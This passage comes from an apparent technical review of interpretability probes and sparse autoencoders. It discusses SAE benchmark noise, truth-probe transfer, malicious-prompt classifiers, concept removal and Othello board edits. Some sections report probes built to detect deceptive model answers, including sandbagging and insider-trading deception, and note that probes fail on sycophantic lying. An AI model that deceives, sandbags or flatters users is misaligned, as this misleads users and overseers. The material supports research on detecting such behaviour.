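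Differences this small may also be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated that two single-run scores from one-latent probes must differ by at least 0.035 to be reliably distinct. A version of the test based on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues lowered this threshold to 0.004. Chanin then trained four variants of one SAE design from three seeds each, and a different variant scored highest on the original one-latent test for each seed.

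Sparse probing scores can reflect how well an SAE has learned the true features. Chanin built artificial activations from 16,384 known features and trained 35 SAEs on them. SAEs with dictionaries closer to the true features generally got higher probe scores, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for most of the relevant tests. But the easiest test, detecting single features with 16 latents per probe, didn't distinguish good SAEs from mediocre ones. Nearly every SAE was over 99% accurate on it, even though the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

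### Sparse coding with a known dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that the poor results of SAEs do not count against superposition or sparse decoding, because SAEs decode badly. Their alternative, sparse coding, has no trained encoder. For each input it searches for the code that minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert y - Wc\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert c\rVert_1 .$$

They use the FISTA algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the whole code to reduce the reconstruction error and then shrinks its entries towards zero. If the dictionary is unknown, they alternate between finding codes and improving the dictionary.

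They tested this on artificial data with known concepts and random directions. Whenever concept 1 was active, the other active concepts came from one half of the list in training and from the other half in the out-of-distribution test. The task was again to decide whether $z_1$ was above 0.5, so guessing would be right about half the time.

With the true dictionary, sparse coding was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts, so the information was still in the activations. With a learned dictionary and up to 500 concepts, accuracy reached 92%, compared with 83% for a linear probe. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the raw activations. With 10,000 concepts, dictionary learning failed and sparse coding was less accurate than the linear probe. Sparse decoding is more accurate than linear probes when the dictionary is good, but no method in these experiments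 learned a good dictionary at the scale where superposition would matter most.

To find out why SAEs did badly, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. They then matched each concept to its best latent and measured the average correlation between the decoded and true concept strengths. With the SAE dictionaries, this correlation stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, whereas sparse coding with its own learned dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95 at scales where learning worked. The columns of the SAE dictionaries had the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions, so even FISTA could not find the right concepts. TopK was an exception with 100 concepts, where its columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true directions, but it lost this advantage with 5,000.

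The replacement experiment shows that a better decoder cannot make up for a bad dictionary, but it does not show that an SAE's encoder would work well with a good one. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave an SAE a larger encoder in a three-concept experiment, it recovered the training combinations almost perfectly but mapped every example of the new combination to one of them.

### Sparse coding on language models

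Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on eight text-classification datasets from *SAEBench*, using activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They fitted the same kind of classifier to each set of codes and to the raw activations, and averaged the results over three seeds.

| Input to the classifier | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sparse coding with a learned dictionary | 95.79% |
| Raw activations | 95.62% |
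| TopK SAE | 94.63% |

Sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the raw activations on six. On a much smaller model, Pythia-70M, it scored 92.38%, while the SAE and the raw activations both scored 92.21%. Sparse coding's lead over raw activations is under 0.2 percentage points in both models, though the results show that it can run with a dictionary of 16,384 entries.

All of these tests were in distribution. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds combinations of natural-language concepts, so they could not test whether linear probes fail on a language model as they do on the artificial data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested changes of language and names, which are a different kind of shift. The near tie on Gemma is not evidence against superposition, because the linear probe in the three-concept example was also perfect until concepts 1 and 3 appeared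 together.

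## How probes perform on new kinds of data

In the three-concept example, the linear probe made no mistakes on the combinations in its training data but was wrong about a third of the time on a new one. Designers who want to rule out such failures test their probes on a different kind of data. They reason that surface cues tend to be specific to one dataset. For example, a word that occurs mostly in true statements in one dataset may occur just as often in false ones in another. A probe that relied on the word would fail on the second dataset, so a probe that still works has probably found the intended factor. If probes on B transfer better than probes on A, the designers may also conclude that B represents the factor in a more general way.

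The strength of the evidence from a successful transfer depends on which cues changed between the training and test data. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes for truth on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". True statements in such data also tend to be plausible text. The log probability that the language model LLaMA-2-70B gives a statement correlates with its truth at 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish–English translations. A probe that detected only plausible text would therefore transfer well from cities to translations. It would fail on negated statements, where the correlations are −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations. For example, the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France.

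### Test designs and recovered accuracy

The simplest test is to train a probe on one dataset and score it on another. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, researchers train the probe on every dataset but one, score it on the one they left out, and repeat for each dataset. Training on many sets of cues makes the probe more likely to learn to ignore the unreliable ones. Researchers can also keep the content and change its wording or format, for instance by negating a statement or putting a question in front of it.

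A low score on new data may simply mean that the new dataset is harder. *How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) therefore divides the accuracy by that of a probe trained on the new data. If $S$ is the source dataset and $T$ the target, then

$$\text{recovered accuracy} = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\mathrm{acc}(S \to T)}{\mathrm{acc}(T \to T)}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}(S\to T)$ is the accuracy on $T$ of a probe trained on $S$. The denominator comes from the best target-trained probe across all fitting methods and layers, which validation data select.

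This ratio can be misleading because guessing scores above zero. Suppose the best target-trained probe reaches 95% accuracy on a dataset with two equally common answers. Guessing is right 50% of the time, so it recovers 53% of that accuracy. A probe that recovers 80% is right 76% of the time, which is only 58% of the way from chance to the target-trained score. If the target-trained probe reaches only 60%, guessing recovers 83%. The share of headroom avoids this problem by subtracting a floor before dividing.

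### Truth probes in 2023 and 2024

Marks and Tegmark built most of their datasets from fixed templates, so that statements within a dataset differed in little except their truth. They found that true and false statements separated clearly in the activations of large LLaMA-2 models, but the direction of separation sometimes differed between datasets. In the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated along opposite directions, while in the 70-billion-parameter model both separated along a common direction.

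Marks and Tegmark explain such reversals with two features. One, which could be truth itself, goes with true statements in both datasets, while the other goes with true statements in the first dataset and false ones in the second. For statements about cities and their negations, the second feature might be how closely two names are associated, such as Beijing and China. A probe trained only on plain statements can use either feature. If the training data also include negations, close association stops predicting truth and the probe has to rely on something else. In a comment on the 2024 study, Marks reported that adding negations usually made the 13-billion-parameter model's probes better on other negated statements but slightly worse on plain ones.

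The 2024 study tested transfer more widely, on Llama-2-13b-chat. It built about 1,500 probes by combining eight fitting methods, 18 training datasets and ten layers, and scored each probe on all 18 datasets. The datasets included film reviews, news topics, science questions and Marks and Tegmark's statements. For a news article, a statement counted as true if it gave the correct topic.

From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy. The best, trained on a topic-classification dataset, recovered 92.8% on average. Its direction was the difference between the average activations of true and false examples. The study presents these results as evidence for a single general notion of truth in the model. But the datasets also clustered by the three papers that had introduced them. Each paper phrased questions differently, so some of the transfer may have depended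 on format.

The study also used a dataset of common misconceptions that sound true to test whether the probes detected only how likely the text was. By this measure, 94.6% of the probes that recovered over 80% of accuracy detected more than likelihood. Many of them still did worse than prompting the model for an answer.

### Truth probes in 2026

Newer work has found clearer limits. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* varies the number of steps needed to judge a statement. Its simplest statements give the location of one city, while harder ones list five cities and state how many are in a certain country. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on single cities transferred well to negated statements and to pairs of statements joined by "and", but poorly to the counting task. Even a probe trained on an intermediate task, with two cities in a list, had an AUROC of only 0.57 on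 lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. According to the same paper, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had already found weaker transfer to difficult question-answering sets than to logical variants of simple statements. The newer experiment suggests that difficulty is part of the reason, although its harder statements were also longer.

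Prompt format also affected the probes. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the probe directions for simple facts were almost perpendicular to those found without the question. At some layers, probes trained without the question lost much of their accuracy on simple facts when it was present. The question improved transfer in other cases. Probes trained on equations with two operations transferred weakly to facts about cities without the question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. The same network can therefore appear to represent truth in one way or several, depending on the prompt.

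In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on different kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one of these transferred well to the others. They failed (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lying, where the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user.

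The probes failed similarly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Under that instruction, a true statement disobeys the user, so Ying and colleagues label it a lie. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would therefore get every label wrong. Probes trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary datasets, so they partly detected truth with the sign reversed.

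Training can change how well probes transfer, even when the architecture stays the same. In both the 8-billion- and the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, probes trained on the other kinds of truth reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying before the additional training that turns a language model into a chatbot. After that training, they reached 0.59 in the smaller model and 0.62 in the larger one. If A were a chatbot and B a model without this training, better transfer in B would be weak evidence about the architectures.

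### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) shows how much the test design can change a score. The researchers trained probes on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to classify 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets as malicious or harmless. When they mixed the datasets and split the prompts at random, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998. They then left one dataset at a time out of training, following *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026). The table compares five kinds of probe on datasets absent from their training.

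| Probe | Mean AUROC per dataset | AUROC on pooled scores | Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 0.796 | 77.5% |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 | 80.0% |
| Neural network, average over all tokens | 0.844 | 0.747 | 79.8% |
| Neural network with learned token weights | 0.918 | 0.810 | 81.0% |
| Neural network with maximum over tokens | 0.879 | 0.839 | 82.1% |

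The random split made the task easier because 22 of the 29 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could usually infer a prompt's label from its source. Earlier work on images suggests that representations often contain information about the source. *OOD-Probe* (Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz, 2022) examined networks trained with 22 algorithms, many of which are designed to make representations independent of the source. In most tests, probes could still predict an image's source, such as whether it was a photograph or a sketch, well above chance. Networks trained with two of the algorithms reached accuracies of 0.97 and 0.98 on digits rotated by an unfamiliar angle, yet probes on the last hidden layer identified the source with accuracies of 0.55 and 0.26. A network can therefore generalise well while retaining cues that could mislead a probe.

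The AUROC columns cover only the seven datasets that contain both harmless and malicious prompts, since AUROC is undefined with one class. The difference between the two columns comes from shifts in the scale of the scores. Suppose a probe gives a harmless prompt 0.1 and a malicious one 0.3 in one dataset, but 0.6 and 0.9 in another. It ranks the prompts perfectly within each dataset. When the scores are pooled, the malicious prompt at 0.3 falls below the harmless one at 0.6, so the AUROC is 0.75. A threshold of 0.5 classifies two of the four prompts correctly.

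Results also varied greatly between datasets. The linear probe's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.164 across the seven held-out datasets, compared with 0.0001 across random splits. On one dataset of harmless conversations involving software tools, all five probes were right less than 3% of the time. On another dataset, the linear probe detected the largest share of malicious prompts, and the probe with the best overall accuracy detected the smallest. If A and B differ by a few points on one held-out dataset, the choice of dataset could easily explain the difference.

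### Why transfer scores drop

If a probe's accuracy drops on new data but its AUROC stays high, the threshold is wrong, and a few labelled examples are enough to choose a better one. The factor can still be as linearly decodable as before.

The new data may also contain less information about the factor, or the network may extract less of it. A probe trained on the target data helps to separate this cause from a poor choice of direction. In the counting task, the probe trained on two cities had a nearly perfect AUROC on its own task and 0.57 on lists of five. A target-trained probe reached only 0.82, so about 0.18 of the drop would have remained even with a probe fitted to the new task. The other 0.25 came from using a direction that did not suit it. (Headroom measures the first part more directly, where researchers can estimate a ceiling.)

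If a probe trained on the target data does well and a transferred probe does badly, the transferred probe may have learned a shortcut. An AUROC near 0, far below chance, is especially informative because it means the probe still separates the classes but ranks them in reverse. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probes on layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on statements about cities and had an AUROC of about 0 on their negations. They had learned a direction whose relation to truth reverses when "not" appears. At layer 7, this direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, while a general direction, which works with and without "not", explained about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated.

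The remaining possible explanation for poor transfer is that the network encodes the factor differently in the new data. Ying and colleagues argue that poor transfer does not establish this, because one probe trained on all their datasets performed well on each of them. One direction therefore worked on every dataset, but training on a single dataset had not found it.

However, such a direction need not correspond to one general concept. Suppose a network encodes truth along a direction $u$ in one dataset and along a perpendicular direction $v$ in another, with activations

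$$h = t\,u \quad\text{and}\quad h = t\,v,$$

where $t$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. A probe along $u$ is perfect on the first dataset and at chance on the second. A probe along $u+v$ is perfect on both, although the network has two separate encodings. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general direction might be a mixture of this kind. Testing the joint probe on a dataset that played no part in its training would help to distinguish a mixture from a shared concept.

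The angle between probe directions is also weak evidence of different encodings. Two probes can point in very different directions and still give almost the same scores, if they differ only along directions in which the activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues therefore compare two probes $a$ and $b$ by

$$\cos_\Sigma(a,b)=\frac{a^\top\Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma\, a}\,\sqrt{b^\top\Sigma\, b}},$$

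where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is partly expected, since a probe whose scores closely follow those of a good target-trained probe must also rank the examples well. The measure needs a target-trained probe, so it cannot predict transfer to data without labels. It does mean that the nearly perpendicular directions found with and without a question in the prompt are weaker evidence of separate encodings than the accompanying loss of accuracy.

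### Different probes on the same activations

A transfer score also depends on how researchers fit the probe. Yoo and Skapars (2026) show this in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, using activations from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained probes to detect deceptive answers in role-playing scenarios, then tested them on answers about insider trading and on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance.

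The researchers first computed the 100 leading principal components of the role-playing activations. A language model then looked at the examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described the contrast between them and rated from 1 to 10 how well it would generalise. The highest score was 6, and the researchers kept the 19 components that received it in both of two runs. They trained the probe on those components alone, without using any target data.

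For comparison, they used labelled target examples to search for the best components, adding one at a time as long as the AUROC improved. They still fitted the probe's weights only on the role-playing data. The table gives the AUROC on the two harder targets.

| Training data and directions | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-playing, 19 components chosen by description | 0.881 | 0.662 |
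| Role-playing, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target data, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The first three rows use the same role-playing activations and labels, and differ only in the directions available to the probe. With the right 8 to 15 components, a probe trained on role-playing did almost as well as one trained on the target. The role-playing data therefore contained the necessary information, and much of the original shortfall came from how the probe was fitted. The third row is an upper bound, because choosing those components requires labelled target data. On a third target, also about insider trading, the ordinary probe already reached 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

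The useful components were hard to identify in advance. The ones with the largest variance did much worse on the two difficult targets. The ones that the ordinary role-playing probe relied on most transferred no better than the full activations. Choosing the ones that a target-trained probe relied on most gave a result below chance on sandbagging. This could be because some components separate deceptive from honest answers in both datasets but with opposite signs, so weights learned from role-playing have the wrong sign for sandbagging.

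Even two standard ways of fitting a linear probe can transfer differently. Marks and Tegmark compare logistic regression with the difference in means,

$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}},$$

where each $\mu$ is the average activation for one class. Consider a representation with two units. Truth, $t=\pm1$, affects only the first unit, while an unrelated feature, $f=\pm2$, affects both, so $h = (t+f,\; f)$. The difference in means points along the first unit. Its probe outputs $t+f$, which has the right sign only half the time. Logistic regression learns to subtract the second unit and recovers $t$ exactly.

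Suppose that $f$ is absent from the new data and another feature, $g=\pm2$, affects the second unit, so $h=(t,\;g)$. The difference in means is always right, while logistic regression outputs $t-g$ and is right half the time. Its correction worked for the interference in the training data but introduces interference here. This may help explain why linear discriminant analysis, which makes a similar correction, transferred worst of the eight methods in *How well do truth probes generalise?*. Marks commented that he had seen the same pattern, with better scores on familiar data but worse transfer than the plain difference in means.

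If probes on B transfer better than probes on A, A may still contain directions that would transfer equally well. B could just have fewer misleading features that vary strongly in the training data. That would be useful in practice, because researchers rarely have labels for the new data that they could use to find better directions. But it would be an advantage under a particular fitting method, so the designers should show that it persists under another.

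### The choice of layer

Comparisons of architectures often probe each network's last layer, which may not be the best layer to probe when the data distribution shifts. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, fitted linear classifiers to the layers of pretrained image networks. In one experiment, they used many labelled examples from the new distribution to measure how much linearly decodable information each layer held. The table gives the improvement, in percentage points, from using the best intermediate layer instead of the last one.

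| Change in the data | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with a different link between colour and label | +16.8 | +1.1 |
| Corrupted images, 10 classes | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| Corrupted images, 100 classes | +1.6 | −0.2 |

A comparison at the last layer would therefore put the ResNet at a disadvantage of almost 16 points on the digits. The transformer might seem to represent digits more robustly only because the ResNet held the useful information in earlier layers. Intermediate layers also helped when the classifier learned only from familiar data, with gains of 7% on the digits and 20% on photographs of faces. In those tests, Uselis and Oh still used some labelled examples of the new data to choose the layer.

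The last layer does worse partly because the new data differs from what the network saw in training. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) probed a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on 11 image datasets. The more a dataset differed from the network's original training images, the more accuracy fell towards the last layers. After they trained the whole network further on each dataset, the last layer gave the highest accuracy. The probe itself was trained and tested on the same kind of images, so the shift was between the network's training data and the new dataset.

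The best module within a layer also changed. On images with motion blur, the activations inside the feedforward network gave 71.2% accuracy at their best layer, compared with 67.8% for the block's output. On clean CIFAR-10 images, they gave 85.3%, compared with 92.1% for the block's output. Odonnat and colleagues suggest that features may be easier to separate inside the feedforward network because the network is four times as wide there. If so, an architecture with wider internal layers could have higher probe accuracy under a shift without representing the factors in a more orderly way.

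*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* extends these tests to 15 vision models and 9 language models. When the researchers trained probes on clean images and tested them on corrupted ones, the best layer to probe was earlier when the corruption was more severe. The accuracy gained by searching all locations also grew with severity. On ordinary tests, this gain reached 10 percentage points for some pairings of vision model and dataset, and about 4 points for language models. It tended to be smaller for vision models trained on more data, so comparing models only at the last layer may exaggerate the advantage of those trained on more data.

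Searching for a better probe location can change which model ranks higher. On Quickdraw, a set of simple drawings, DINOv3 scored 61.0% at its last layer and DINOv2 scored 59.6%, but both reached 68.0% at their best locations. Across 24 text-classification tasks, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model led Qwen3-8B at the last layer, 58.9% to 57.6%, but Qwen led at the best locations, 61.6% to 61.3%. These best-location comparisons are not fully reliable, because the researchers chose the locations by their test scores. It would be fairer to choose each model's location using separate data with a similar shift, then score both models on the test data.

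## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Searching every layer for the best probe score finds where a factor is easiest to read, but the network may not use the factor there or anywhere else. Suppose a layer receives two activations, $h=(h_1,h_2)$, and computes its output from $h_1$ alone. If $h_2$ equals an object's position, a linear probe predicts position perfectly, yet changing $h_2$ has no effect on the output. More generally, if the next layer computes $Wh$, changing $h$ along any direction $v$ with $Wv=0$ does not affect the result.

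### Properties that the training task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that cannot help them in training. Their networks learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the answer. The comparison data had the same number of examples but mixed tenses. The researchers then trained small neural-network probes to predict the tense of new sentences. They repeated the experiment with data in which every subject, or every direct object, was singular.

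The table gives the results for a recurrent network that averages its activations over the words of a sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Probe accuracy, property varied in training | Probe accuracy, property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues instead trained the networks on the full dataset from random embeddings, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. So if A and B start from different embeddings, a difference in their probe scores may have little to do with their architectures.

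Networks can also encode noise. In an artificial task, a network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. Probes detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance. They were less accurate on networks with smaller representations, although those networks performed the task equally well. Probes may therefore detect a factor more accurately in a wider architecture because it has room to keep information it doesn't need.

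The constant-tense experiment shows that the networks did not need to learn tense, but it does not rule out that tense affected their answers. A network trained only on the past tense might still respond differently to a sentence in the present. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output.

### Removing a property by projection

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from BERT's activations and measured how well it could still predict words. For a probe with a single direction $w$, the removal step is the projection

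$$h' = Ph, \qquad P = I - \frac{ww^\top}{w^\top w}.$$

This projection subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along $w$ and leaves the rest unchanged, so $w^\top h' = 0$ for every input. A probe for several classes has a matrix $W$ with one row per class, and the projection becomes $P = I - W^{+}W$, where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$.

One projection rarely removes all the information about a property, because a new probe can often predict the property from other directions. The researchers trained another probe on the projected activations, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a linear probe was at most one point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

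The table gives the results for BERT's last layer. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76% (11%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 90% (13%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92% (32%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
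| Named entity | 133 | 94% (86%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85% (59%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83% (59%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified phrase boundaries from BERT's activations far better than guessing did, but removing the information about phrase boundaries slightly improved BERT's word prediction. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal. This is weak evidence about probes in general, because there were only six properties and the number of directions removed ranged from 22 to 738. The largest removal, for grammatical relations, left only 30 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations for predicting words.

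The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the task. In these tests, the word to be predicted was visible in the input. When Elazar and colleagues masked it, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The effect of removal also varies by layer. With masked words, removing the 12-tag part of speech harmed prediction most around layer 3 and at the last layer, although probes could read it accurately only towards the end of the network. Comparing A and B only where probes read the factor best could therefore miss the layers where each network relies on it.

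### How removal can damage other information

The projection removes whatever the probe used, which may include more than the intended property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can use other features even when the property has its own dimensions and those dimensions predict it perfectly. The proof concerns max-margin probes, which place the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

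Suppose that each activation vector is $(m,g)$, where the sign of $m$ gives a person's profession and the sign of $g$ their gender. A main classifier reads only $m$. The probe for gender has six training examples:

$$(1,1),\ (-1,3),\ (1,3) \quad\text{and}\quad (-1,-1),\ (1,-3),\ (-1,-3).$$

The first three have one gender label and the last three the other. A probe that reads only $g$ is always right, and its nearest examples are at distance 1 from the boundary. A probe along $w=(1,1)$ is also always right, but its nearest examples are at distance $\sqrt2$, so max-margin training chooses it. Removing $w$ gives

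$$(m,g)\;\mapsto\;\left(\frac{m-g}{2},\;\frac{g-m}{2}\right).$$

The example $(1,3)$ becomes $(-1,1)$, which reverses the main classifier's answer about profession. The classifier never used gender before the removal, but its input now depends on gender. Another round of removal could eliminate the one remaining dimension and all information about profession.

Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in trained language models. They trained classifiers on data in which the concept to be removed had only one value, so it could not help predict the label. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Repeated projection reduced this classifier to chance accuracy whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the probe's data. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that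 the classifier relied on negation.

Removing random directions cannot rule out this error, because random directions do not target features correlated with the property. Elazar and colleagues also ran a more relevant control, in which they gave the removed labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Word prediction recovered fully for the 12 part-of-speech tags but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other useful information. This criticism applies less to the finding that BERT hardly needs phrase boundaries when the word is visible, since removing too much would normally make predictions worse.

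### Editing the board in an Othello model

An edit can give stronger evidence than a removal if researchers know how the output should change. In Othello, altering one disc changes which moves are legal. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used this to test a transformer that they had trained to predict legal moves from sequences of earlier moves. They adjusted its activations $h$ by gradient descent,

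$$h' = h - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L(p(h),B')}{\partial h},$$

until a nonlinear probe $p$ read a board $B'$ that differed from the real one in a single square. The loss $\mathcal L$ measures the mismatch between the probe's output and $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. If $B'$ had $N$ legal moves, the researchers compared them with the model's $N$ most probable moves and counted false positives and false negatives.

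*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) replaced the gradient descent with one addition, $h' = h + \alpha w$, where $w$ is a linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at the chosen square.

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, boards reachable in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
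| Gradient descent, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Adding a direction to change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Adding a direction to erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

These edits show that the directions affect the model's moves in the way their labels imply, which probe accuracy could not show. The unreachable boards are especially good evidence because the model could not have memorised the legal moves for positions that never occur. Poor probe accuracy also doesn't show that a model ignores the information, since linear probes for black and white had done poorly even though the model was using the board.

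In one example from Li and colleagues, the next layer restored the original disc after a single edit, so they edited every layer from a chosen one onwards. An architecture that recomputes a factor in several layers could therefore seem not to use that factor if researchers edited only one layer.

A successful edit also does not show that the direction explains the whole computation. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the model often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the complete board. Edits still worked in those positions, with an average of 0.11 errors. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has a simpler way of finding legal moves when few squares are empty, in addition to the one that uses the board.

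An edit may also work with a direction fitted to a different task. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained a single transformer on standard Othello and a variant that deletes captured discs. The probe directions for the two games had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67, but probes from standard Othello edited the variant's boards almost as well as the variant's own probes. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the games share a representation of the board, but note that editing all eight layers may be a stronger intervention than necessary, which could hide differences between the directions.

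*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the comparison to seven language models and reports that they learned similar board features. This makes it plausible that the models use those features in similar ways, but confirming it would require editing the features in each model.

### What linear connections imply

The success of linear directions in Othello fits the argument in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that whatever a transformer reads through linear maps must lie in a linear subspace. Let $W$ be such a map, for instance the matrix that produces the scores for the next token, and suppose that a weighted sum of its outputs, with weights $\phi$, gives the value of a feature:

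$$\phi^\top W h = w_f^\top h, \qquad w_f = W^\top\phi.$$

If two inputs have the same value of the feature, their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to $w_f$. This readout therefore depends only on the component of $h$ along $w_f$, and $w_f$ is the same for all inputs.

The proof is sound but establishes less than the title suggests, because it applies only to features that a linear map can decode. The paper includes that condition in its definition of a feature. The theorem therefore explains why a probe finds a direction for information that later parts of the model read linearly, but it does not show which information they read this way. A later layer can also combine several linear readings nonlinearly. In the three-concept example of superposition, two ReLU steps recovered a concept that no linear probe could read correctly on every combination. The paper also excludes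 features that act through nonlinear gating, such as the matching of queries and keys that attention uses to select tokens.

It also doesn't follow that the network uses every linearly decodable factor. A factor is linearly decodable if some linear map can read it, but the network may not contain that map. In the opening example, a probe could read $h_2$ even if the next layer used only $h_1$.

An experiment in the same paper shows that a network with a nonlinear readout can do well at its task even when linear probes do badly on its activations. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of its linear output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe for the answer on the same activations reached only about 20%. With some random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle,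 and the linear probe succeeded as well. An ordinary transformer could not show such a gap, because its output layer is already a linear classifier for the answer.

### Tracing what builds a probed direction

Because the residual stream is a sum of the outputs $o_k$ of earlier components, researchers can divide a linear probe's score among them:

$$w^\top h = \sum_k w^\top o_k .$$

Nanda and colleagues used this property to find where the Othello model computes which squares are empty. Attention heads in the first layer copy the played moves to later positions, in a direction nearly opposite to the probe's "empty" direction (average cosine similarity −0.86). The probe distinguished empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before these heads and 98.9% after them.

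Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, extend the tracing to nonlinear layers. They replace each feedforward network with a transcoder, which approximates its output as a sum of sparse features, and trace which features contribute to a probe's score. They also trace the features that contribute to the next token. They then remove features that appear in only one of the two traces. In Gemma-2-2B the results were:

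| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | – | 41.9 | – |
| Only in the probe's trace | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next token's trace | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both traces | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

So most of the toxicity score could disappear without changing the next token. This makes sense when a text quotes an insult in a neutral report, because the model may represent the insult without repeating it. But part of the separation comes from the design, since Palit and colleagues chose each set of features for being absent from the other trace. Features that appeared in both traces did affect the next token in many cases. Features that leave the next token unchanged may also influence later ones. For truthfulness in Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe's own features hardly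 changed the probe's score, so the tracing doesn't work equally well everywhere.

A less direct measure uses gradients. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, calculate how sensitive the prediction loss is to each direction in the activations. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning a probe's directions, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, the share of sensitivity in those directions is

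$$\pi = \frac{\sum \lVert U^\top g\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert g\rVert^2}.$$

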